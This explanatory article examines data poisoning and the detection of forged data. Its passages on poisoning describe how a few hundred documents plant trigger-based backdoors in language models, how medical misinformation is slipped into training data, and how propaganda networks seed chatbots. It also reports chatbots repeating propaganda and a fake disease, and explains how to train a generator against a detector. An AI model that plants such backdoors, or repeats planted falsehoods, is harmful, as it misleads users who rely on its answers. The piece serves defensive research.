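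Wikipedia could copy articles in random order, or hold each copy back for a day and add the corrections trusted editors make during that time. By the team's figures, waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism editors catch from 50% to 90%.

Neither defence is easy to apply to Common Crawl, which has no editors to correct its pages and no trusted earlier version to compare them with. Developers could exclude material that doesn't appear on many different websites. An attacker would then need many websites, as the Pravda network already has, with about 150.

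### Why 250 documents can be enough

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how much poisoned material an attacker needs to place in a language model's training data. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. These documents taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise, a kind of hidden response called a *backdoor*.

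The team measured success by how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output. An increase of 50 meant the text was noticeably damaged. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, while attacks with 100 documents failed. The largest models did not need more poisoned documents than the smallest, even though they trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

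In earlier experiments, researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. The difference is large. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. The last column below is calculated from that average.

| Model size | Training tokens | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
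| 600 million parameters | 12 billion | 0.0035% | About 7,100 |
| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion | 0.00016% | About 155,000 |

If 250 documents are enough at any dataset size, larger datasets make the attack easier, because developers collect from more places and an attacker has more opportunities to plant something. Larger datasets would make the attack harder if attackers needed a fixed percentage of the data, since they would have to plant more documents. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the dilution of the planted documents by clean text.

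The choice of backdoor probably matters too. An unusual trigger phrase rarely appears in clean text, so adding more clean text does little to contradict what the model has learned about it. But many true statements contradict a false claim about a common drug, and a larger dataset will usually contain more of them. The fixed count may therefore hold for triggers and obscure subjects but not for well-known facts.

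Smaller experiments gave similar results for other backdoors. The team resumed training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model saw, even when their share of the data varied from 0.1% to 5%. The team also poisoned the fine-tuning data of a small Llama model to make it comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack's success.

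The researchers did not test whether the backdoors survive the further training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot. In the Pythia experiment, more training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. They also did not test models above 13 billion parameters, or more complicated behaviour such as a harmful action by an AI agent. They put the poisoned documents straight into the training data, so they did not test whether the documents would get past a quality filter. Pages full of random tokens would probably fail an ordinary filter, though poisoned documents written in fluent prose would not.

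### Medical misinformation

Fluent false statements are closer to what an attacker might publish. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang, Alyakin and colleagues (2025) implanted false medical information in a popular training dataset. According to the hospital system NYU Langone, the risk of medically harmful output rose significantly when as little as 0.001% of the training data was misinformation. The most popular open benchmarks for medical models did not reveal which models were poisoned, possibly because false facts barely change an average score.

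If each document were as long as Souly's, 0.001% of 260 billion tokens would be about 1,550 documents, or six times the number that produced a backdoor. This only gives a sense of scale, since the two teams used different data and measured different harms.

*Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (2025), a later study of fine-tuning, also found that benchmark scores stayed level after poisoning. Harmful advice became more common as the share of poisoned examples rose. This is consistent with the finding that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share, because both rise together in a dataset of fixed size.

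As a defence, Alber and colleagues proposed checking a model's answers against a *knowledge graph*, a database of relationships such as which drug treats which disease. In a simulation, the check caught 91.9% of the harmful content that poisoned models generated. Its usefulness in a clinic would also depend on how many correct answers it blocks, especially if harmful ones are rare.

The check is only as reliable as the graph, and programs often build such graphs from published papers. In *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues investigated whether an attacker could use a language model to poison the graphs. If a fabricated paper adds a false relationship to the graph, the check could approve that false claim. Developers could reduce this risk by recording which papers support each relationship and requiring several independent ones.

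### What a chatbot learned and what it looked up

Many chatbots search the web while answering a question, which is called *retrieval*. The program adds text from the search results to the user's question, and the model writes its answer from both. False claims from a web page can therefore appear in an answer soon after the page is published, even if no model has trained on it.

A developer can stop a chatbot from retrieving a website by blocking it, but a model that learned a claim in training may repeat it even with search switched off. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from a research group at the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, calls full retraining the only fix. This is too strong as a general rule, because training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor in Pythia, but did not remove it.

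Dates can help show whether a chatbot learned a story in training or found it by searching. If the story was first published after the model's training data ends, the chatbot must have found it by searching. Older stories require another test, such as asking the same question with search disabled. Researchers with access to a raw model can also check whether it completes a known document, much as others did with the microscopy phrase.

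### The Pravda network and the first audit

The Pravda network, which is separate from the sites at Pravda.ru, republishes material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers in dozens of languages. In early 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated that the network published 3.6 million articles a year. The nonprofit's researchers coined "LLM grooming" to mean publishing material to influence language models. Their article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, describes this as the network's potential intent.

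Few people read the sites. One English-language site had only about 955 visitors a month. That makes sense if the intended audience is software, but the operators may only want to justify their budgets. Russian campaigns often exaggerate their influence for that reason, and a count of published articles would help them do so even if nobody read the articles.

NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) made the network widely known. NewsGuard, which tracks misinformation, tested 10 chatbots on 15 false claims the network had spread. It asked about each claim with a neutral prompt, a prompt that assumed the claim was true, and a prompt designed to produce misinformation. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33.55% of 450 responses, rejected them in 48.22%, and gave no clear answer in the rest.

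Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, criticised the audit for not publishing its full set of prompts, using obscure questions, and not properly separating answers that repeated a claim from those that flagged it as disinformation. NewsGuard's own scoring rules counted an answer that repeated the claim as misinformation even if it urged caution. A third of the prompts were designed to produce misinformation, so the 33.55% is a poor estimate of what ordinary users see. But those prompts don't explain all the misinformation, since four of the ten chatbots said yes when asked simply whether fighters of Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Donald Trump.

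### Grooming or gaps in coverage?

Alyukov's team ran their own test in April 2025 and got much lower figures.

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Questions | 15 claims, each in 3 styles | 13 prompts, each entered 4 times in 2 cities |
| Responses | 450 | 416 |
| Repeated or supported a false claim | 33.55% | 5% |
| Linked to the Pravda network | 12.4% | 8% |

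The two tests' results differ much less on links than on repeated claims. Alyukov's team took five of their prompts from NewsGuard, and those produced Pravda links in 14 of 160 responses, or about 9%, compared with 12.4% in NewsGuard's test. The choice of chatbots could explain the gap, since nearly all the links in the later test came from Microsoft's Copilot. Most of the disagreement is therefore about how the chatbots used the pages they found. Of the 34 responses with Pravda links in the later test, only four used them to support a false claim. But about a third of the others presented the sites as one side of "conflicting reports", which gives the sites more credit than they deserve.

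The later test is also small, with only 13 different questions for each chatbot, and Google's Gemini produced about two thirds of the 21 responses that supported false claims. In November 2025, a commentary from the University of Technology Sydney, UTS (2025), reported what it called an anecdotal test, in which ChatGPT and Copilot rejected two of the claims NewsGuard had tested and linked to fact-checkers.

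Alyukov and colleagues attribute the links to *data voids*, subjects on which a search finds little reliable information. They argue that if the network had successfully groomed the chatbots, links to it should appear in answers to many kinds of question. In their test, all 34 links came from narrow questions about details that mainstream media had not covered. The 96 responses to the three prompts about widely debunked claims contained no links to the network.

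This is good evidence that gaps in coverage matter, but it doesn't rule out deliberate manipulation. A campaign that publishes millions of articles would have the most effect where nobody else has written anything, whether or not it aimed for those gaps. According to Lawfare, false stories can spread across fringe websites in this way until AI systems pick them up. Alyukov's team accept that a campaign could target data voids, but they consider it unlikely here because the network translates pro-Kremlin material whether or not other media cover it. Their argument is about the operators' intentions, which don't change the result for a user who asks about an obscure claim.

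Both explanations mostly concern retrieval. When asked about the effigy, one chatbot cited a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025, two weeks before NewsGuard published its audit on 6 March. A company could hardly have trained a new model on the article and released it in that time. Blocking the sites would help with such cases, though NewsGuard warns that the network keeps adding domains and that the same claims appear in the sources the network copies.

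### From Common Crawl into a model

DFRLab looked for evidence that propaganda had entered training data as well. In November 2024 its researchers found only 37 articles from the Pravda network's English-language site in Common Crawl, but a year later there were roughly 40,000. The site publishes a list of its pages for crawlers, which makes them easy to collect. The network's material can also enter training data through Wikipedia, where contributors have cited its sites as sources, according to DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*.

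The researchers then ran a completion test on the raw version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, giving it the opening sentence of each document. They could not do this properly for the Pravda network, because the model's training data ends in December 2023 and most of the network's articles are newer. For older material the results varied:

| Material | In Common Crawl | Result with Llama |
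|---|---|---|
| A 2023 article on Ukrainian "biolabs" from RT, a Russian state broadcaster | At least 17 copies | Reproduced almost word for word |
| Pages from "Reliable Russian News", part of a Russian campaign called Doppelgänger | Nearly 10,000 | Not reproduced |
| Articles on sites linked to Glassbridge, a pro-China operation | Pages without article text | Not reproduced |
| A Chinese state broadcaster's press release, circulated through Glassbridge-linked sites | Readable text | Reproduced almost word for word |

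The Glassbridge propaganda articles probably failed to get into training data because their sites load the text with a program that runs in the reader's browser. Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run such programs, so it saved the pages without the articles.

The RT result is strong evidence that Llama trained on that article, though the text could have come from a copy outside Common Crawl. The failure with Reliable Russian News is harder to interpret. Meta may have filtered the pages out, or the model may have trained on them without memorising the wording, since models mostly memorise text that they see repeatedly. Even a model that can continue RT's text from its opening sentence may still answer a question about biolabs accurately. DFRLab did not report testing this, and its prediction that the 40,000 Pravda pages will "almost certainly" skew future models goes further than its evidence.

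### A disease that nobody has

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, planted false information to show her students how it spreads. She invented bixonimania, a skin condition around the eyes supposedly caused by looking at screens, and her team mentioned it in blogs. According to Tangermann's *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI*, the team also uploaded two fake studies to a preprint server in 2024. Both have since been removed.

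The researcher who invented the disease bixonimania describes her experiment in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. Her papers about the disease contained obvious clues that it was fake. They came from a nonexistent university in a nonexistent city, stated that the whole paper was made up, and thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. Several popular chatbots still treated the disease as real. When she described the symptoms, they first suggested conjunctivitis, allergies and other possibilities, and suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned screen time.

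Osmanovic Thunström attributes the result to the use of Common Crawl in training, but retrieval could explain it equally well. She noticed "immediately" that chatbots had picked up the blogs and preprints, and models trained on new data normally take much longer to reach the public. She also mentions that chatbots now take in live information from the internet. Nobody can tell how much the models had learned in training without answers from the same models with search switched off.

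The invented disease is a clear example of a data void. Because the disease didn't exist, there was no reliable information about it, and a few blogs and two preprints could supply everything a search engine found. The hoax is therefore good evidence that chatbots accept unsupported claims about new subjects, but weak evidence that someone could change their answers about a well-documented disease such as diabetes.

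People repeated the mistake too. *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* reports that three researchers in India cited the preprints as genuine in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal. The journal retracted the paper after an inquiry from *Nature*, according to AI Central. Later, a popular social media thread claimed that ChatGPT had diagnosed 40 million people with bixonimania, but that number was OpenAI's estimate of all the health questions ChatGPT receives each day.

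### When one model's output becomes another's training data

The *Cureus* paper gave the invented disease a new source that lacked the original's jokes about the Starship Enterprise. Osmanovic Thunström believes the paper made chatbots more confident that the condition was real. Synthetic training data could have the same effect. If a developer asks a model to rewrite a web page as a tutorial and a list of questions, a false claim on the page may appear in both without the website's name or other signs that it was unreliable. A filter that blocks the original site would miss the rewritten versions.

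A backdoor should spread less easily in this way than a false belief, which can appear without a trigger whenever the subject comes up. The models that Souly's team poisoned behaved normally without the trigger, so a second model trained on their ordinary text should learn little or none of the hidden behaviour, unless some of the prompts used to generate that text happened to contain the trigger.

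These are predictions, and the poisoning experiments described here did not test them by training a second model on the first model's output. Such a test should also measure whether the false claim becomes more or less common from one model to the next. Rewriting might remove the claim if the second model draws on better sources, or multiply it if the developer makes many versions of each page.

### Planted sensor readings

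Evidence of deliberate poisoning in sensor and scientific datasets is limited to laboratory demonstrations. Carlini's altered pictures are the clearest example involving recorded data, while the work on medical knowledge graphs concerns data extracted from papers. There is no well-documented case of anyone planting fabricated sensor readings in a public dataset to change what a model learns.

The organisers of the simulated sailing races sent computed positions to a ship-tracking site, and someone who wanted to plant false data could in principle do the same. Fabricated temperatures would have to pass quality checks such as Google's 5 °C test, which limits how wrong each reading can be.

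Smaller errors that hardly change a whole network's average could still matter locally. If 20 false stations that read 4 °C too warm joined 30 real ones in the same region, the region's average would rise by 1.6 °C. A weather model does more than average its stations, so its forecasts might change by more or less than that. Researchers could measure the effect by adding false stations to a private copy of the data and comparing the forecasts at nearby real stations.

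Poisoning training data is slow and uncertain, so an attacker would also need a reason to choose it. Someone who invents a temperature log to get past an inspector benefits immediately, while someone who tries to poison a weather model benefits only if a developer trains on the data and releases the model. Most fabricated readings are probably made for other purposes, but a developer who collects them will still train on them.

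## Why is a realistic simulation hard to tell from a recording?

A recording depends on an event and on the instrument that registered it, and a program can imitate both. If it does this well, a single simulated reading contains almost no evidence of its origin, and there is a mathematical limit on how often any detection method can classify it correctly. More readings from the same source can expose a small mistake in the simulation, but compression and copying often remove the evidence first. A real instrument can even record a simulated event. In 2010, some physicists secretly produced a signal in their team's detectors. Their colleagues examined it for months and voted unanimously that it was good enough to announce as a discovery.

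### How to simulate a thermometer

To simulate a weather station, a program first needs the air temperature, which it can take from a weather model. It then has to imitate the thermometer's response. A thermometer takes time to warm up or cool down, so its reading *s* moves only part of the way towards the air temperature *T* in each time step:

*s*(new) = *s*(old) + (1 − e^(−Δ*t*/*τ*)) × (*T* − *s*(old))

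Here Δ*t* is the length of the time step and *τ* describes how slowly the thermometer responds. If *τ* is one minute and the air suddenly cools by 5 °C, the reading falls by 3.2 °C in the first minute and by 4.3 °C in the first two. A program without this calculation would produce jumps too fast for such a thermometer to record.

Next, the program adds random noise and a small calibration error, and rounds the result to as many digits as the station reports. Finally, it adds faults, because a five-year record without a gap would look suspicious. It might drop some readings and repeat others, as a stuck sensor would. Real faults tend to cluster, for example when a storm cuts the power, so dropping 1% of readings at random is a poor imitation.

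A camera simulator works in the same order. It computes the scene and its lighting, then the blur and colour fringes of the lens, then the sensor's noise, and finally the compression of the file.

### Generators that learn the faults too

A generative model learns from recordings that already contain the noise and faults, so it doesn't need a separate program for each of these steps. In the iNaturalist forum thread *Gemini 3.5 Flash & Species Accuracy*, a contributor describes giving Gemini a slightly out-of-focus photograph of a jumping spider and asking for a new image based on it. The result had realistic sensor noise and the same lack of sharpness. This was an informal trial with two photographs, but it suggests that poor quality is weak evidence that a picture is genuine.

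Real cameras also produce faults that look artificial. *Reality Perception Gap* (Liu, Luan and colleagues, 2026), a test of detectors for AI-manipulated video, included real footage in which the focus drifted in and out or fast objects appeared skewed. These faults resemble generator errors and can cause false alarms.

Some generators learn by competing with a detector. In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, one network (the generator, *G*) turns random numbers *z* into data, and another (the discriminator, *D*) estimates the probability that an item is real. Di Martino and Delmastro (2025), in *Challenges and Limitations in the Synthetic Generation of mHealth Sensor Data*, give the quantity that the two networks compete over as

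E[log *D*(*x*)] + E[log(1 − *D*(*G*(*z*)))]

where *x* is a real recording and E is an average. Training adjusts the discriminator to make this quantity larger, which means giving real items high probabilities and generated items low ones. It adjusts the generator to make it smaller. Ideally, training ends when generated data has the same distribution as real data, and the discriminator gives every item a probability of 0.5.

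The same method works against a detector that somebody built for another purpose. A developer who can run the detector can train a generator until the detector's scores no longer separate its output from recordings. The detector is then useless against that generator, and a verdict of "real" is no longer evidence. Another detector may still work if it relies on different features, because the training only removes differences that affect the first detector's score. (Diffusion models, the other main type of generator, learn to remove noise from recordings step by step and need no discriminator.)

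### The limit for any detector

The *total variation distance*, or TV, measures how much two probability distributions differ. For any set of possible readings, a real sensor and the simulator each have some probability of producing a reading in that set. TV is the largest difference between these two probabilities across all such sets. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

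The readings that a detector flags form such a set. The simulator's probability of producing one of them is the true positive rate, and the real sensor's probability is the false positive rate, so the two rates can differ by at most TV. With equal numbers of real and simulated items, this gives

accuracy = (TPR + 1 − FPR) / 2 ≤ 1/2 + TV/2

*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) explains that a detector that knows both distributions exactly can reach this limit. Such a detector flags every item that the simulator is more likely to produce than the real source. No amount of computing power can improve on that.

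Suppose a thermometer's random errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.20 °C, and a simulator uses 0.19 °C, which is 5% too small. The errors are independent, and the detector has the true air temperature, so it can calculate each error. The total variation distance (TV) between the real and simulated error distributions is then about 0.025. The best rule for a single reading is to flag it as simulated if its error is smaller than 0.195 °C in either direction. This catches 69.5% of simulated readings but also flags 67.0% of real ones, so it is right only 51.2% of the time.

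When several readings come from one source, the best rule is to compare their root-mean-square error (a kind of average that gives large errors more weight) with the same threshold.

| Readings from one source | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 51.2% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 1,000 | 87% |
| 3,200 | 98% |

With 3,200 readings, both error rates are about 2%. A station reporting every minute produces that many in a little over two days. If the simulated noise were only 0.5% too small, the detector would need roughly 100 times as many readings to reach the same error rates.

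The example assumes that every real thermometer has exactly the same noise. If the noise differs by 5% between individual thermometers, 3,200 readings may be enough to show that the noise was 0.19 °C but not whether the thermometer existed, and more readings from the same station would not help. A forgery that matches the real distribution exactly also can't be detected from the readings, however many there are.

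### Does the limit doom detection?

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, applied this reasoning to language models. They proved that no detector's AUROC can exceed

1/2 + TV − TV²/2

A detector can catch 90% of machine-written texts and wrongly flag 1% of human ones only if the total variation distance (TV) between the two kinds of text is at least 0.89. Sadasivan and colleagues argue that better language models imitate human text more closely, so TV shrinks and even the best detector becomes less accurate.

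The proof is sound, but it doesn't show that TV is shrinking. Nobody can measure TV directly for ordinary text, because there are too many possible texts. Sadasivan's team trained small networks on an artificial language with sequences of three tokens, and compared four sizes of GPT-2 after merging its whole vocabulary into five groups. Larger models had a smaller TV in both tests. But merging the vocabulary hides most differences between texts, so the GPT-2 test shows only that the remaining differences shrank. Developers also don't train chatbots only to imitate people, and chatbots have habits that are less common in human writing, such as using em dashes, which Pew's researchers counted.

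Chakraborty and colleagues replied that a detector often has more than one text to judge, such as the many posts from a social media account. If TV is 0.1 for a single post, the AUROC can't exceed about 0.6. But as long as the two distributions differ at all, the best possible AUROC approaches 1 as independent posts accumulate. The number of posts needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/TV², as in the thermometer example. The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) also calls the conclusion from single texts pessimistic because it leaves out the length and number of texts.

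The two results are consistent because both follow from the same inequality. Detection depends on how many independent items come from one source, and on whether the detector has that information. A weather station or a website may supply enough items, but a single web page by an unknown author does not. He and Govindan's detector made fewer errors with 15 pages per site than with one. Readings taken a minute apart may share much of their error, so 3,200 of them can contain as little information as a few hundred independent ones.

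More data helps detection much less when only some of the readings are fake. Someone who inserts ten false temperatures into 10,000 genuine ones hardly changes the noise of the whole series. I think this is the more serious problem for sensor data, because a forger often needs to change only the readings that matter.

### What compression and resampling remove

Compressing real and simulated files in the same way cannot improve the best possible detector's performance, because that detector could have compressed the originals itself. In practice, compression usually makes detection harder because it discards fine detail, where many detectors look for traces of a generator.

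Liu and colleagues tested detectors on 10,000 videos, about 70% of them AI-manipulated. They copied the compression settings of six platforms, including WhatsApp, TikTok and X, and re-encoded each video between one and 20 times, as happens when people repost it. In a separate test of repeated compression, the AUROC of a detector called WaveRep fell from 0.93 to nearly 0.5 within five re-encodings. Another detector, Skyra-RL, fell from 0.74 to 0.63 before any compression because of newer generators and different content.

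None of the 18 detectors tested caught more than 15% of the fakes at a false positive rate of 1%. Some detectors score above 97% on older benchmarks, but Liu and colleagues note that this is partly because the real and generated videos in those benchmarks differ in frame rate or file encoding. A detector can use those differences to tell the videos apart without learning anything about generation.

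Keeping fewer readings has a similar effect. If someone kept only the reading closest to each hour, as Google's weather team did, about 53 of the 3,200 one-minute readings in the example would remain. The best possible accuracy would then fall from 98% to about 60%. Rounding the readings to whole degrees would also hide most of the noise.

Context can be more informative than the signal, and it is just as easy to lose. For example, a table with only times and positions would have lacked the receiver data that showed that the sailing boats were simulated.

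### The LIGO blind injection

Gravitational waves are tiny distortions of space, produced for example by merging black holes. In 2010 nobody had detected one directly. The LIGO observatory had detectors in Washington state and Louisiana, and its partner Virgo had one in Italy. The detectors used lasers to measure mirror movements as small as a ten-thousandth of a proton's diameter.

The analysts had agreed that a few colleagues might secretly add one or more false signals, or none, to test the whole procedure. A record of what, if anything, they had added would stay in a sealed envelope until the analysis was finished. According to LIGO, staff saw a strong signal on 16 September 2010, within about a minute of its arrival. It rose in pitch, as physicists expected from two merging stars or black holes, and it seemed to come from the constellation Canis Major, so they called it the "Big Dog".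 They alerted several robotic telescopes and a space telescope, which found no afterglow but covered only a small part of the area the signal could have come from.

*Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence* (Abadie, Abbott and colleagues, 2011) reports that the injection team moved the detectors' mirrors in the pattern a passing wave would cause. The instruments correctly recorded this staged movement. The team simulated the wave, but the instruments' response, noise and faults were real.

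To test whether noise could have produced the event, the analysts shifted one detector's data in time relative to the other's by more than a wave takes to travel between the sites, so any remaining coincidence had to be chance. The first 100 shifts could show only that chance would produce such a coincidence less than once in 23 years. The analysts then tried every possible five-second shift over four months of data, which was equivalent to 200,000 years of observation. They found five coincidences at least as strong as the event, or one every 40,000 years. Because they had searched for six kinds of event, they raised the estimated rate to one every 7,000 years or so.

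They also checked seismometers, microphones, magnetometers and other environmental sensors, and found nothing that could explain the signal. The Louisiana detector had registered a loud fault nine seconds before the signal ended, but the signal lasted less than four seconds, so the two did not overlap. These checks were good evidence against noise and equipment faults, but they could not rule out a colleague moving the mirrors, which would produce matching signals just as a gravitational wave would.

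The collaborations drafted a discovery paper, an independent committee reviewed the work, and the members voted unanimously that the work was sufficient for an announcement. On 14 March 2011, about 400 people watched in Arcadia, California, or by video as the envelope was opened, and learned that the signal was an injection.

The simulation contained two mistakes. The injection team meant to imitate a neutron star merging with a black hole, but an outdated model of the wave made the signal look like two black holes merging. A sign error at one detector also moved the apparent source to the wrong part of the sky. The analysts easily recovered the intended values once they knew about the mistakes, but nobody had identified either one before then because the result still looked like a possible event.

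The blind injection tested whether analysts could find a signal, so it shows less about whether they could catch a forger. The analysts knew that an injection was possible and deliberately treated the signal as real. The injection team also controlled the detectors, which an outside forger would not. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence in LIGO and Virgo* (2010) reports that a quality check rejected another blind injection in an earlier run, but because of ground vibration in Louisiana, not because of any sign that the signal was simulated.

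LIGO (2017) credits the practice of blind injection with giving every scientist a reason to doubt their first belief. It also made a genuine discovery look suspicious. When the first real gravitational wave arrived in September 2015, a scientist quoted in LIGO's *New Territory* immediately concluded that somebody had made an injection without marking it. He asked the colleague he suspected, who had not done it, and then assumed the blind injection team had. A LIGO technical note about the signal has a section on "rogue injections".

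The 2010 data is now in a public archive. GWOSC's *blind_injection* page there describes it as a simulated signal, but a copy of the data could easily lose that label.

### Can people tell the difference?

Recent tests show that people are often only slightly better than chance at telling generated images and video from real ones. Liu and colleagues asked 212 undergraduates and 13 AI specialists to judge 22 of the team's video clips, and the specialists did no better than the students. In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026) showed 87 people 18 real and 18 generated clips. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) used pictures chosen to be difficult. *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025) compared everyday scenes with more unusual ones.

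| Test | Material | Correct on real items | Correct on generated items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Compressed video | 67% | 45% |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | Video animated from a still image | 64% | 79% |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | Real video extended beyond its frame | 64% | 49% |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | Video generated from text | 64% | 43% |
| Pavão | Difficult images | 54% overall | 54% overall |
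| *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* | Everyday images | 80% | 58% |
| *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* | Unusual images | 79% | 40% |

Participants in Liu's test were right 54.7% of the time. Calling every clip fake would have given 54.5%, because 12 of the 22 were fake. But the researchers had deliberately removed several clues by changing the speed of some videos and cropping the edges of others, where generators often make visible mistakes. People who look carefully at ordinary posts may do better. The test by Sarfraz and colleagues used only six clips for each method, so one unusually convincing clip could change a method's result considerably.

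Fake videos can contain evidence of fabrication that people miss. In Liu's test, the gap between people's true and false positive rates was about 0.11. A detector called D3 achieved a gap of 0.30 on the full collection, so the total variation distance (TV) between real and fake videos there must be at least about 0.30, and 65% accuracy is possible on equal numbers of each. But D3 wrongly flags 44% of real videos, which makes it unsuitable for cleaning a dataset.

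Practice can help people recognise generated images. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, people who had seen a few examples recognised 56% of generated images, up from 42%, and also became slightly better at recognising real ones. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports that 30 minutes of training improved the judgement of US government analysts. The training took place in 2024 and pointed out patterns in images available then, so the result doesn't show that the same advice works on newer generators.

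Most such tests also show people one item at a time and give them no way to investigate it. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) therefore studies a Reddit forum where users discuss suspicious media together. Outside a test, people can search for the original source, which is how some of the most popular fakes of 2026 were identified.

### War footage from computer games

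Modern combat games simulate vehicles, explosions and light, and players can record the result as video. In March 2026, during the war between the United States, Israel and Iran, a clip that supposedly showed an American warship shooting down an Iranian jet received more than seven million views. According to PC Gamer's *A War Thunder clip shared on social media*, the governor of Texas shared it and later deleted his post. The news agency AFP traced the clip to the game War Thunder. The ship in it was the USS Tennessee, which the US Navy decommissioned in 1947, and the plane appeared to be a German rocket fighter from the Second World War.

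Another clip, posted on 28 February, showed two jets bombing a city. The person who shared it wrote, "It doesn't even look real!" PC Gamer's *Once again, Arma 3 gameplay is being passed around* (2026) reports that other users' notes correctly called it game footage but named the wrong game. The media watchdog PressProgress found a nearly identical video from December 2024 on a South Korean YouTube channel, which had clearly labelled it as a game. The label disappeared when others copied the video. In September, Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Of Indian Air Force MiG-29 Crashing And Ejecting Pilot* (2026) identified another War Thunder clip, which people had shared as a real crash.

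Bohemia Interactive, the developer of Arma 3, has published signs for recognising such clips, including very low resolution, darkness, missing sound, and few people in motion, because natural human movement is hard to simulate. Visible parts of the game's controls are strong evidence, but the other signs are weaker because someone filming a real event on a phone at night may also record a dark, blurry video.

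Some people film a computer screen with a shaking camera, according to the same guidelines. The video contains the noise and lens faults of a real camera, much as the LIGO signal contained the noise of a real detector. A test would correctly show that a camera took the video, so detecting the fake requires knowing what the camera was filming.

### Where generators still fail

Generators have more difficulty when several signals must fit together. Di Martino and Delmastro tested six models on wearable sensor recordings from three collections of 15 to 30 people each. Each model had to produce ten seconds of an electrocardiogram and skin conductance at the same time. An electrocardiogram records the heart's electrical activity and repeats with every beat, while skin conductance changes slowly and rises when a person sweats under stress.

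TimeGAN produced extremely poor data for both signals. TTS-CGAN could imitate either signal but had trouble generating both together. In one collection, it reproduced the heart signal very closely but skin conductance poorly when the researchers rescaled the training data, and the reverse happened without rescaling. BioDiffusion, a diffusion model, did best overall and handled both signals in all three collections, though the researchers found that current methods have trouble keeping different signals consistent.

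These results date from 2025 and come from models trained on fewer than 18,000 short samples per collection, so newer models with more data may do better. Ten seconds is also very short for a recording of skin conductance. A convincing day-long recording would have to show the heart speeding up and the skin beginning to sweat at times that fit what the person was doing.

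## Can false readings be caught by comparing them with other sensors?

Comparing a reading with those from other sensors can expose a forgery that looks ordinary by itself. The strongest comparisons use a different kind of sensor that the forger doesn't control. For example, satellite images can be used to check the position a ship reports. But a comparison can miss a forgery if the forger changes all the compared readings consistently, and it can wrongly flag a rare event that really happened.

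### A warm evening at Charles de Gaulle

Météo-France, the French weather service, has an automatic station at Charles de Gaulle Airport near Paris. In April 2026 Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events, used only that station's readings to settle bets on the day's highest temperature in Paris. *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets*, in The Straits Times, reports that on 15 April the recorded temperature reached 18.8 °C in the late afternoon and began to fall, then jumped from 16.9 to 21.9 °C in 12 minutes. *France investigates temperature spikes that led to big payouts on Polymarket*, in The Spokesman-Review, places the jump between 9 and 9:30 p.m. and reports that the temperature was back at its earlier level half an hour later. That jump set the day's highest recorded temperature, as did a jump of about 4 °C around 7 p.m. on 6 April.

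The table applies five common checks to the reading of 21.9 °C. The range, rate and dewpoint limits come from MADIS, the American system that pools station readings, and are only examples. The April record comes from data.gouv.fr's *Fiche climatologique* (2026), which gives Météo-France's statistics for Roissy, where the airport is, and has records since 1974.

| Check | Limit or comparison | Reading on 15 April |
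|---|---|---|
| Possible range | −60 to 130 °F | 71.4 °F: passes |
| Past extremes | April record of 28.6 °C | 21.9 °C: passes |
| Rate of change | 35 °F in an hour | Rise of 9 °F: passes |
| Agreement at one site | Dewpoint no higher than air temperature | Would pass if someone heated the air |
| Agreement with neighbours | Change at nearby stations | No matching change: fails |

A stricter limit on the rate of change would have caught the jump. Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist whose company certifies weather insurance, noticed the first jump because he had set his phone to alert him to extreme swings. A limit of 4 °C in 12 minutes would also flag many thunderstorms, which can cool the air that fast. A limit only on rises in the evening, when air normally cools, should raise fewer false alarms.

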